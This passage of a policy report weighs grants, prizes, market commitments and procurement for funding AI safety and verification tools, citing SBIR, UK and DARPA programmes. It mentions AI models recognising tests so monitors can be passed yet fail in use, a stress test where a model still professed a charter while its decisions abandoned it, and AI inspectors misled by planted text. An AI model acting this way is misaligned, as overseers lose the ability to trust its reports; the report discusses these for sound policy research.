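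The last problem, and probably the worst for safety tools, is that a tool can meet the specification without being useful. Suppose the firm could spend £2 million on a tool that has a 90 per cent chance of passing the government's test but is useless in practice. The tool would have no private customers, but the firm could expect £10.8 million from the commitment, a profit of £8.8 million, whereas an honest attempt would only break even. With a grant, the most the government could lose is £3.6 million.

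### What small-business grants achieved

Some of the best evidence on grants comes from Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a programme through which 11 US federal agencies fund research at small firms. Firms compete for a small first award to test an idea, and the winners can apply for a larger second one. Neither award requires firms to contribute their own money. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) covers more than 4,500 firms that applied to two Energy Department offices between 1995 and 2013.

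Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many awards there would be. Each competition had an average of 11 applicants and 1.7 awards. Howell compared firms just above the cut-off with firms just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. These firms were so alike that which of them won was close to random. Comparing all the winners with all the losers would have been misleading, because the winners were probably better firms to begin with.

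The first award was worth up to $150,000 in 2013. It raised a firm's later patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them, by about 250 per cent. It also raised employment by 19 per cent and revenue by 15 per cent. In *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), an early draft of this research, Howell found that the awards raised a firm's chance of attracting venture capital from 10 per cent to 19 per cent. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Howell found stronger effects for firms that were short of money. Howell also thought it unlikely that the awards worked because investors took them as a sign of a firm's quality.

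The second award, worth up to $1 million, achieved much less for nearly seven times the money. It doubled a firm's citation-weighted patents but had no detectable effect on jobs or revenue. This comparison is weaker because too few firms applied for Howell to use the cut-off, but the likely bias would have made the award look more effective than it was. Howell suggests a reason for the smaller effect in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an overview for NBER, the American economics research organisation. Almost 40 per cent of first-round winners never applied for the second award, and a disproportionate number of them had raised venture capital. The rules excluded firms that changed their business strategy or were more than half owned by investors, including some of the most promising ones.

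Small first awards also make sense in the example of the £6 million tool. If the first £1 million pays for a prototype that exposes half of the projects that are going to fail, 35 out of 100 projects would stop there and 65 would go on to spend the other £5 million. The average cost would fall from £6 million to £4.25 million, and the gap that public money has to fill would fall from £3.6 million to £1.85 million.

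Officials also have to decide whether to keep funding the same firms. Howell found that each earlier award reduced the effect of a new one on patents by 20 per cent. Cohen, Feldman and Stern, who took part in official reviews of SBIR, defend repeat winners in Issues in Science and Technology (2026). They argue that firms need time to learn how defence works, and that repeated awards maintain a group of small companies with rare skills. They report that SBIR firms attract more than four dollars of other defence funding for every dollar of defence SBIR money, but good firms would have attracted some of that funding without the awards. The argument about skills is stronger, and it may well apply to testing AI for biological or cyber risks. But a government that wants to keep a skilled team available could pay for that as a service, rather than ask for a new invention each year.

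All these results concern money, jobs and patents. Howell had no data on whether anyone deployed the technology. A programme for safety tools could also produce thriving companies without reducing risk.

### How much to specify

In the late 2010s the US Air Force ran two kinds of SBIR competition at the same time. Conventional topics specified what it wanted, such as a durable conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. Open topics let firms propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost in each kind of competition, using a sample of 2,283 firms that had never won an SBIR award before.

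An open award raised a firm's chance of winning a later military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, of attracting venture capital by 12 points, and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. A conventional award had no positive effect on any of these, although it did raise the chance of winning another SBIR award. Open topics attracted younger firms, but this didn't fully explain the difference, because firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions also did better with open awards. Among the conventional topics, the vaguer ones did more for innovation.

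Howell and colleagues think open topics worked partly because firms could offer technology the military didn't know about, then show investors that a very large customer was interested. The American defence department can follow a small award with a much larger order. One early open winner, the weapons company Anduril, went on to win at least $756 million in military contracts by 2023. No buyer of AI safety tools has a budget close to the department's, so an open competition for these tools would probably have weaker effects unless a government also set aside money for later purchases.

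Tax credits leave even more to the market, and the evidence for them is discouraging. Most American states give credits to angel investors, wealthy individuals who fund young companies. Howell and co-authors found that the credits raised the number of angel investments by about 18 per cent but did not appear to create high-tech firms or jobs. Much of the money went to deals that would have happened anyway, often involving company insiders or the founder's family. Credits for research spending might do better, but they also reward spending that a company had already planned.

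### The vaccine commitment

The best-known test of an advance market commitment involved a vaccine against pneumococcus. According to NBER's *Price Guarantee Spurred Vaccine Development for Poor Nations*, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, when the bacterium was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) explains that donors paid manufacturers a premium on the first doses, and in return the manufacturers agreed to keep supplying the vaccine at lower prices for years afterwards. A price cap kept the vaccine affordable. Without one, a company can develop a vaccine with public help and then charge far more than it costs to make.

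*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports three vaccines, more than 150 million children immunised and an estimated 700,000 lives saved. By 2019, coverage in countries supported by the vaccine alliance Gavi had reached 49 per cent, slightly above the worldwide average of 48 per cent.

How much of this the commitment caused is disputed. Wyeth and GlaxoSmithKline already had new vaccines in late-stage development, and the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive thought the commitment was unlikely to speed up their trials. The head of Wyeth's vaccines business told the magazine that it might instead make the company rethink its manufacturing decisions. Wyeth was making three to four million doses, and vaccinating every child in the world would have taken 250 million.

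The commitment therefore probably did more to get vaccines made and delivered than to get them invented. Coverage also rose faster than for rotavirus vaccines, which had no such commitment. The comparison is useful, but it covers only two products, and other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

An equally generous commitment could be wasted on a safety tool that is nearly finished. If the firm in the example had only £1 million left to spend and a 90 per cent chance of success, it would expect £7.2 million from private customers and go ahead without help. A £12 million commitment would then cost taxpayers £10.8 million on average and change nothing, unless it also required the firm to supply more customers or charge them less.

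### What carries over to safety tools

A large payment tied to one fixed test is a poor way to start paying for monitoring tools. Researchers can test a vaccine by counting how many vaccinated children fall ill, but a monitoring tool has to catch behaviour that may be rare or may not have happened yet. AI models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a tool could legitimately pass an official test and still fail once the model is in use.

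Officials can make the test harder to game by keeping some of the cases secret and replacing them regularly, having a separate team try to defeat the tool, and spreading payments over several years of use. They can also subsidize only sales where the customer pays part of the price. This helps weed out products nobody wants, but customers can rarely tell a good monitor from a bad one, and they may only want a certificate to show their insurers. Most of these precautions require skilled testers.

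The lessons from the grants are easier to transfer. A government could describe the problem, such as agents that exceed their permissions, fund many small prototypes, and let teams change course when an idea fails. It would still need people who can recognise a good proposal. Commitments look better suited to physical products for resilience, such as masks or diagnostic tests, because buyers can measure their quality and the obstacle is often factory capacity. They could also help spread a software tool that has already been shown to work in practice.

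### The British scheme and its first winners

The UK is trying several of these instruments through Sovereign AI, a government unit launched in April 2026. Its R&D Procurement Scheme buys research and development from British start-ups and other small and medium-sized firms. The scheme opened on 31 August with up to £100 million, and by December ministers were describing it as a £180 million programme.

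Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) describes contracts worth £250,000 to £10 million, most of which should be worth £1 million to £3 million. Firms don't need a minimum turnover or cash reserve, they keep the intellectual property, and they can get money in advance if cash flow would otherwise keep them out. The contracts pay for testing technology in real settings once it has moved beyond early research, so a team with only an idea would need other funding.

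The government announced the first two winners on 2 December 2026, in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Arondite, a defence company, received £3.1 million to extend a platform that the Royal Navy and other forces already use, so that they can switch between AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. Doubleword received £2 million to give government access, over 18 months, to openly downloadable AI models running on British infrastructure. It aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output.

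Neither is mainly a safety project. The Cabinet Office presents the ability to swap models quickly as a gain in adaptability and strategic autonomy, though it would also help if a model turned out to be dangerous.

Safety is nevertheless among the scheme's aims. The scheme opened with four challenges. Two, on defence and computing efficiency, match the winning projects, and the others concern health service productivity and the safe use of AI agents. For the agent challenge, which the National Cyber Security Centre supports, Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* asks for an evidence-based and preferably automated way for an organisation's security chief to judge the risk of a particular agent in a particular setting. Firms can also propose monitoring and controls that reduce the risk. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* says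 this work should help to enable safe adoption across the economy, so it also has a commercial purpose. In October HM Treasury named "AI security, assurance and safe adoption" among the uses of the scheme's extra money. techUK welcomed this, but noted that the government's separate plan for developing independent AI assurance had no funding line of its own.

The design partly follows the American evidence, in that it starts from problems, is open to new suppliers and lets them sell the results elsewhere. But its typical contract is closer in size to the second SBIR award, which had little effect, than to the first, which had a large effect. The announcements also include no promise that a department will buy what works, and techUK sees a route from successful pilots to actual contracts as one of the main things the unit could offer. The Cabinet Office says the next round opens on 7 December.

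The same unit runs the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which typically buys stakes of £1 million to £10 million on market terms. Sovereign AI lists "Trust, Safety & Assurance" as one of the fund's five priority sectors, but its early investments were in other sectors. Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company* (2026) reported stakes in Callosum, which works on AI infrastructure, and Ineffable Intelligence, which is developing algorithms that learn from experience. The fund then invested in Fractile, a chip designer, in November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). A fund that invests on market terms will favour companies with large markets, and tools that mostly protect people other than the buyer rarely have large markets.

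Sovereign AI has also offered start-ups up to a million processor hours each on public supercomputers, with trust and assurance among the eligible fields. At an assumed £2 an hour, the full million hours would be worth £2 million. That would fill more than half of the £3.6 million gap in the example, but only if the firm needed that much computing power. The unit also awards grants for shared datasets and automated laboratories. The UK government's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* covers assurance but excludes ongoing operating costs, which are a large part of the cost of keeping a test suite up to date.

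### Matching the instrument to the problem

When a shared tool mainly needs upkeep, a permanent budget works better than any of the seven instruments. Where customers exist but see no reason to act, insurance or procurement conditions that require audits may achieve more than a subsidy. For the other problems, the table gives a reasonable first choice.

| Problem | First choice | What to check before paying |
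|---|---|---|
| A small team has a promising idea but can't afford a prototype | Small first-stage grant | Whether the team would go ahead anyway, and who can judge the result |
| Everyone agrees on the goal, but nobody knows which method will work | Prize, with some money in advance for small teams | Whether an entry could win without solving the real problem |
| A product works, but suppliers won't build the capacity to provide it widely | Advance market commitment | Whether buyers can measure quality, and whether the law binds future ministers to pay |
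| A public body has a problem it can describe but doesn't know the solution | Early-stage procurement with an open topic | Whether the body has money for an order after the trial |
| A safety company has paying customers but can't find investors | Public equity | Whether safety and profit pull in the same direction |
| Many firms already do useful work, and officials can't tell which deserve more | Tax credit | Whether firms can relabel spending they had already planned |
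| Skilled researchers lack machines | Free computing access | Whether they also have the staff and model access to use them |

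## Funding new safety tools

A new safety tool goes through six stages between a research problem and daily use. A funder chooses the problem, pays several teams to try different approaches, and gives them access to AI models and hardware. Independent testers then try to defeat the tools the teams build, a first customer puts one into service, and finally someone takes over maintaining it. Public programmes tend to stop after the prototype, before the tool has a customer.

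### From research problem to daily use

Funders need expert advice to choose a problem, but the experts often have a commercial interest in the choice. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends developing specifications for top-level security testing and ways to manage the risks of AI agents. Three contributors work for Irregular, which tests AI systems for developers and governments, and another co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that monitors agents. They disclose that the recommendations could expand the market for their companies. The advice may still be right, but a funder should also consult the people who would have to use the tools.

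Funding several approaches makes sense when nobody knows which will work. Five teams with unrelated ideas, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, have a 67 per cent chance of at least one success. If all five pursue the same idea, their chance may be little better than 20 per cent. Selection panels tend to reduce this variety. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), proposals that span several disciplines win funding less often, and two reviewers agree on the details of a proposal little more often than chance. One European foundation has responded by drawing lots among applications that pass a quality threshold.

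The Forum wrote this white paper with CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, after consulting researchers and funders in ten countries. It covers independent research on how AI could help people attack computer systems, and identifies five obstacles:

- AI safety researchers and computer security specialists have no shared way of modelling threats.
- Teams can't easily reproduce or compare each other's test results.
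- Most independent researchers depend on developers for access to the best models, and developers can withdraw it.
- Teams with little computing power underestimate what a model can do, because measured ability rises with the computing power spent on the test.
- People who know both machine learning and practical security can earn more at well-funded laboratories.

Larger grants would help pay for computing power and salaries but would do little to improve access. Money also arrives slowly. An American philanthropic funder told the Paris Peace Forum that five months from a call for proposals to payment was probably the best case. Some researchers said threats they had planned to study were out of date before their projects began.

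Researchers in the consultation described work that was too applied for research funders and too immature for anyone who pays for implementation, which helps explain why programmes stop where they do. Many governments don't fund outside researchers. Germany's new AI security institute and Japan's AI safety institute evaluate models but don't fund external research, and Italy directs up to €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity to companies through venture capital.

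A government could help new safety tools into use by paying for their first deployment. The most important test of a monitoring tool is running it on a developer's real systems. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of IFP's August report, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that CAISI pay frontier companies to deploy control and verification technologies, and that it place its own staff inside those companies.

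### The Alignment Project

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is Britain's largest public grant scheme for AI safety. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions for applicants: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them.

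UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, an announcement from DSIT, the British science ministry. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists the other funders, which include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, the Canadian research institute CIFAR, UKRI, and the British research agency ARIA. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also contribute, as do philanthropic and investment funds such as Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund.

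Pooling money gives researchers some protection if one funder drops out. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, ending a research fund that had committed about $30 million to AI safety in nine months. Including developers among the funders also involves the most likely users of the research, though it may give developers some influence over which ideas receive money.

UK AISI received more than 800 applications for alignment research grants from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60 projects in eight countries. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and averaged about £450,000 if all £27 million of the funding went to those projects. Teams can also get cloud computing, credits for using commercial AI models, and advice from AISI's researchers. Such credits usually let a team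 query a model but not examine its inner workings.

Most of the projects AISI has described are early research. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules, incentives and limits on an AI system's memory could shape its behaviour. Neither project is close to producing a tool that companies could install.

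The project has also helped fund research that tests other people's methods. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined a technique in which developers train a model on many documents about good behaviour before teaching it to act as an assistant. The main experiment used 190 million tokens (fragments of text) of documents describing dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of rules even when a cheaper crew is available. The researchers then trained the model on 8,192 sample decisions in which the charter and the cheapest option led to the same choice.

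When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. But when Baines and colleagues replaced just 164 of the sample decisions with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a test that only asked about its values would have missed the change. The researchers had to work from public descriptions of the technique, so frontier companies may use it differently. Even so, this kind of research is a good use of public money, because a developer that relies on a technique has little reason to publish evidence that it is fragile.

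UK AISI opened the first round on 30 July 2025, according to its *How to apply*, and announced the awards almost seven months later. It promised a second round for summer 2026. By August it had made no second-round awards and thought a similar programme unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

AISI's smaller Challenge Fund is much faster, with decisions due within about ten weeks of an application. UK AISI's *Grants* describes awards of £50,000 to £200,000, which AISI normally pays monthly in arrears once a team has reported on its milestones. Paying in arrears limits what taxpayers can lose but is awkward for a small non-profit with no reserves.

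### Safeguarded AI and AI Forge

ARIA funds ambitious research that might not happen otherwise. Its *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme to build open-source tools for formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets a written specification in every case. Ordinary testing covers only the cases somebody tries. Under the plan, AI agents would write both the software and the proof, and a small trusted program would check the proof, so nobody would need to trust the agents. People would still have to make sure that the specification described the right behaviour.

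ARIA planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work. It cancelled that part in 2025, shortly before applications closed, because frontier models were improving so quickly that many of the abilities it wanted would soon exist anyway. It redirected the £18 million set aside for the team to the tools themselves. David Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Once a programme has started, funders rarely reassess what companies would supply without help, but in this case the answer had changed within two years.

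The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA invited bids until 1 July 2026 from teams that would build and verify critical components, and from others that would try to break them. An earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, showed that the approach can work. Its verified components, which included the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort the proofs required grew steeply with the size of the system, and ARIA is betting that AI can reduce it.

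ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme ends in late 2027. In the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, current director Ammann lists the toolkit's maintenance, documentation and governance among the questions still to settle. ARIA has planned for adversarial testing, but with about a year left it may still need to find someone to maintain the toolkit.

The closest American programme, AI Forge, has made less progress. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) developed it with CAISI and announced it on 1 June 2026 (DARPA, *AI Forge*, 2026). It covers interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers), control of AI systems, and resistance to deliberate attacks. DARPA based the research challenges partly on a January workshop with eight frontier AI companies and officials from across the defence department (DARPA, 2026). *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026) reports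 15 challenges and awards of $750,000 to $3 million per project. By late August the programme had 129 participating institutions but no active projects, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*.

### Verifying how AI chips are used

Verification technology would let one company or government check how another uses its AI chips without learning its secrets. Two countries might agree, for example, that certain data centres will run existing models but not train new ones. Today they would have to trust each other, carry out intrusive inspections or shut the data centres down. IFP describes four other ways to check that such an agreement is being kept.

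| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Metering | Devices attached to a data centre record its power use, which differs between training a model and running one | The operator can disguise the work or tamper with the meter |
| Verification built into chips | Secure hardware reports facts about the code that a chip is running | Current chips do this only in a limited way |
| Spot checks | An automatic system repeats a small sample of computing jobs and compares the results with what the operator declared | The operator may leave some jobs or whole data centres undeclared |
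| AI inspectors | A trusted AI system reads secret records, reports only whether a breach occurred, and then loses its memory of them | The operator can plant text that misleads the inspector |

Spot checks work on the same principle as tax audits. Suppose the system repeats 1 per cent of jobs, chosen at random, and always recognises a forbidden one. If a banned training run consists of 300 jobs, the chance of catching at least one is:

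1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95

A violation that needs only one job would go undetected 99 times out of 100. Spot checks are therefore much better at catching large training runs than at catching a single dangerous request. They also don't cover undeclared data centres, so IFP wants intelligence agencies to look for those.

Some promises may be impossible to verify, such as a promise to use a training method only to make models safer. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, rules for AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years with serious effort. Detailed rules for AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, face severe political obstacles.

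#### Why no single firm will pay

Verification could also be useful in ordinary business. An earlier Institute for Progress essay, *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, compares AI to used cars before the odometer, when buyers couldn't tell how far a car had travelled. With the right hardware, a developer could prove that its model had passed a safety test without handing the model over.

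A company that paid for verification technology on its own would probably lose money. A developer gains little from proving that it complies with an agreement that doesn't exist, and governments are unlikely to sign one until they can check compliance. A chipmaker would have to redesign its products before many customers had asked for the change. Outsiders would want to inspect the design before trusting it, but rivals could copy it if it were open. The Institute for Progress says no company has all the necessary skills, resources and incentives. Even by an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on verification.

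#### The proposed consortium

IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium that CAISI and industry would lead together, with some funding from philanthropists. The consortium would decide what needs verifying and by when, give grants to technical teams, and coordinate the later stages.

IFP's proposal would start with hardware that teams are allowed to tamper with and even break. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes perhaps tens of millions. IFP hopes that AI and cloud companies will donate much of the equipment.

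Small prizes would go to anyone who solved a well-defined problem, such as working out from meter readings what a data centre is doing when its operator is trying to hide it. Another target is more efficient zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing anything else. They still require far too much computation for large AI models. An earlier industry-funded competition, ZPrize, paid out more than $4 million for faster versions, and the average improvements ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times.

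A larger contest would test the technology against cheating. Companies or national AI institutes would each receive a small computing cluster and make mock agreements about how to use it. They could then win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. IFP accepts that no contest would reproduce the attacks a major power could mount against a real treaty.

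Finally, the consortium would coordinate a pilot data centre to show that the parts work together at a reasonable cost. Intelligence agencies would try to defeat it. If they failed, companies would have a complete design to copy.

IFP gives no total cost for the consortium or the data centre. The earlier essay estimated that the chip-based part alone would cost around $30 million over three years. That would pay for a prototype demonstrated in realistic conditions, after which industry would take over. The published figures therefore only cover work up to the prototype, which is where public programmes usually stop. The experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much in confidential computing, a related technology that protects data while a chip is processing it.

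The proposal's weakest point is probably its American leadership. IFP concedes that US government involvement could reduce other countries' confidence in the technology, but considers speed more important. That is risky, because an agreement with China can't rely on checks that China doesn't accept. The Oxford report suggests a data centre that both sides have verified. Verification equipment can also give attackers new ways into a data centre, and chips that can report how they are used could be made to block certain uses, a power some governments would want for reasons unrelated to safety.

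### When a safety tool also speeds up AI

A tool that makes AI models more reliable also makes them more useful, so funding for safety tools can also speed up AI development. This is called the dual-use problem. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed it partly for safety reasons, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

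Current programmes face the same problem. One Alignment Project grant funds a Stanford team to research a more predictable way to train models. The team will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance. Dalrymple said that ARIA would release its toolkit openly so that frontier companies could use it to improve their models' formal reasoning. DARPA's *AI Forge* lists faster adoption of AI by industry and government as an expected benefit, and an NSF official said the programme would "propel advancements in AI capabilities".

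A funder can ask three questions before paying: who gains, how soon, and whether the developer can release the tool selectively.

Timing is the easiest of these to estimate. IFP reports that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling at least tenfold each year. At exactly that rate, a cheaper training method brings progress forward by:

time gained in years = log10(old cost / new cost)

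A method that cut costs by 10 per cent would bring progress forward by about 17 days, and one that halved costs would bring it forward by about three and a half months. The effect would be smaller if developers were about to find the method themselves, and larger if efficiency were improving more slowly. The funder can compare this speed-up with how much sooner the safety benefit would arrive.

The table applies the questions to four kinds of tool.

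| Tool | Who gains | How soon | Can release be selective? | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter for data centres | Parties to an agreement | Once there is an agreement | Yes, but an open design builds trust | Fund it and publish the design |
| Test for knowledge of biological weapons | Testers and the public | Immediately | Yes, to approved testers | Fund it and keep the questions secret |
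| Toolkit for proving software correct | Defenders and AI developers | Developers may gain first, because defenders have to rebuild their software | Only before open release | Fund it and give defenders early access |
| More predictable training method | Mostly AI developers, unless it also makes models easier to steer | Any gain in speed may come first | Only until publication | Fund the steering experiments first and review the results before publishing |

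Supporters of funding dual-use work argue that companies won't adopt a safety method that makes their products worse. They can also point out that public grants are tiny compared with what developers already spend on performance. The Paris Peace Forum estimates that the world invests about $400 in AI capabilities for every philanthropic dollar spent on AI safety and security research. IFP argues that rapid progress may depend on reducing the risks.

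Opponents reply that unreliability is one of the main barriers to using AI agents for important work. If researchers make agents reliable, companies will give them more authority and investors will provide more money, perhaps before anyone can supervise the results. Total spending is also a poor guide to influence, since training models on human feedback began as a small research topic and spread across the industry. The two sides disagree largely about whether developers would soon have found the same method anyway, which is hard to know in advance.

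Funding a tool that would greatly speed up developers' work often both raises the dual-use problem and risks wasting public money, because developers have good reason to pay for such a tool themselves. The decision is harder when developers would build a tool but keep it private, as they might with software that finds and repairs security holes. Public money can buy hospitals and power companies early access to such tools, even if the spending also helps the developers.

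## Strengthening shared software and biological defences

Early access to a tool that finds security holes protects a hospital only until attackers have an equally good one. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese models, and models anyone can download, are about eight months behind the frontier. In August they expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*, Anthropic said when it announced Mythos that the model was too dangerous to release publicly, and AISI found it better at attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before. A refusal built into one company's model may therefore delay attackers by only a few months, so lasting protection has to come from outside the models.

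Such protection is largely a public good, since a PHP update or an early warning of an epidemic helps many people who didn't pay for it. Companies pay for some of this work, and OpenAI funded the audit that found the PHP flaws. AI developers also have a commercial interest in stronger defences. Fist and colleagues think the US government might not have restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable if software had been more secure and defenders quicker to repair it. But a company tends to favour the software its own customers use, and it can stop paying when its priorities change.

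### From finding a flaw to removing it

A software flaw remains dangerous until someone has found it, confirmed that an attacker could use it, written a fix, persuaded the software's maintainer to accept the fix, and got users to install it. AI has sped up the first three steps far more than the last two.

| Step | What AI can do | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Read the code and work out which inputs could break it | Choosing what to search and giving access to private code |
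| Confirm it | Produce an input that triggers the fault | Judging how serious the fault is in a real system |
| Write a fix | Draft and test a repair, often within an hour | Checking that the repair removes the cause and changes nothing else |
| Get the maintainer to accept it | Summarise the evidence | Deciding what to do, especially if the fix would break other software |
| Install the update | Test the update on a copy of the system | Arranging downtime and replacing software too old to update |

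The last step can take much longer than all the others. Health care organisations take 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, a US health official said in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. That is about 16 months, twice the head start that Fist and colleagues estimate. If a frontier model found a flaw today and a hospital took the average time to patch it, attackers with a downloadable model could exploit it for about eight months. If writing the fix took one of the 16 months and an AI system cut that to an hour, the hospital would still be exposed for about seven months.

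### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best public test of AI on the first three steps is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. Each team's system ran for about 143 hours without human help, with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for commercial AI models. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, including the network analyser Wireshark, and the systems searched for them. Most of the flaws were new, though they resembled old ones, so a model couldn't simply reproduce the answer from its training data.

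The scoring favoured repairs, with up to six points for a working fix and up to two for proof that a flaw existed. Teams could also earn up to one point for judging whether someone else's report was correct, and a bonus for correctly linking their findings about the same flaw. Late answers earned as little as half the points, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score.

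Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and fixed 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a fix. In the semi-final a year earlier, the shares found and fixed were 37 and 25 per cent. DARPA first announced slightly lower shares for the final because it had counted 70 planted flaws, and some accounts still use them.

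DARPA also reported an average cost of about $152 per task, but a task means any successful submission, such as a correct judgement of someone else's report, so this is not the cost of fixing a flaw. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending on computing and AI models at $359,000. The teams fixed 43 planted flaws and submitted patches for 11 real ones, so the average cost was about $6,600 per fix. A single system would probably cost less per fix because the seven teams' systems repeated one another's work, but the $6,600 excludes two years of salaries.

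#### Fixes that pass the tests and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, analysed the results behind the scores. Team Atlanta won with nearly 80 per cent more points than the runner-up, largely because its system kept running while its closest rivals' systems stopped partway through. Many of the 63 flaws were also fairly easy to find. Ordinary fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, could find 34 of them. The finalists found another 22 that fuzzing missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to language models.

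To test how reliable the repairs were, the researchers gave the same flaws to two simpler AI systems and had human reviewers check every fix that passed the automatic tests. The reviewers rejected 38 per cent of one system's fixes and 46 per cent of the other's. Some fixes stopped the crash but left its cause in place. One repair to an image program produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The AI models cost $341 to run, and the manual checking took two person-weeks.

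Among the finalists, the top two teams got 84 and 79 per cent of their patches right, but two others got only 32 and 23 per cent. Zhang and colleagues used an AI model from early 2025 for their comparison, so current models would probably do better. But a maintainer who receives a fix from a stranger still has to check it, and even a 5 per cent error rate is high for code that runs on millions of machines.

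#### What happened to the tools

DARPA asked finalists to release their systems for anyone to use, and offered another $1.4 million for applying them to important real software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000 of that money, which works out at $10,000 per flaw.

Companies that run critical infrastructure have been harder to reach. Theori, the third-placed team, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some didn't understand how the tools would work on their systems, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others were interested but couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits, which came second, did better by working with the US health department on medical devices. Public money produced working tools, but adoption seems to have depended more on finding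 an organisation that could bring hospitals and their suppliers together.

The systems are also poorly suited to small software projects. In the competition, they ran on large cloud clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, and many volunteer maintainers have neither the money nor the time to set up such a cluster. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest could reward systems that run on a single ordinary machine.

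### Paying the people who maintain shared code

Maintainers were short of time and money long before they began receiving AI-generated reports. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The flaw let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received around $2,000 a year in donations.

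Within weeks the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen technology companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. The money paid for full-time developers and an audit of OpenSSL's code. This helped the project that had failed, but the initiative was less good at identifying which project would fail next. In December 2021 a severe flaw appeared in Log4j, a free Java component that volunteers maintained and thousands of companies used.

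Germany tried to act earlier. In 2022 its economics ministry funded the Sovereign Tech Fund, now the Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays to maintain open-source software that the economy depends on. By late 2024 it had committed more than €20 million to about 60 projects, or roughly €350,000 each on average. The results are hard to evaluate because nobody can count the flaws that maintenance prevented. A rise in reported flaws may even be a good sign, since maintainers with more funding look harder for them.

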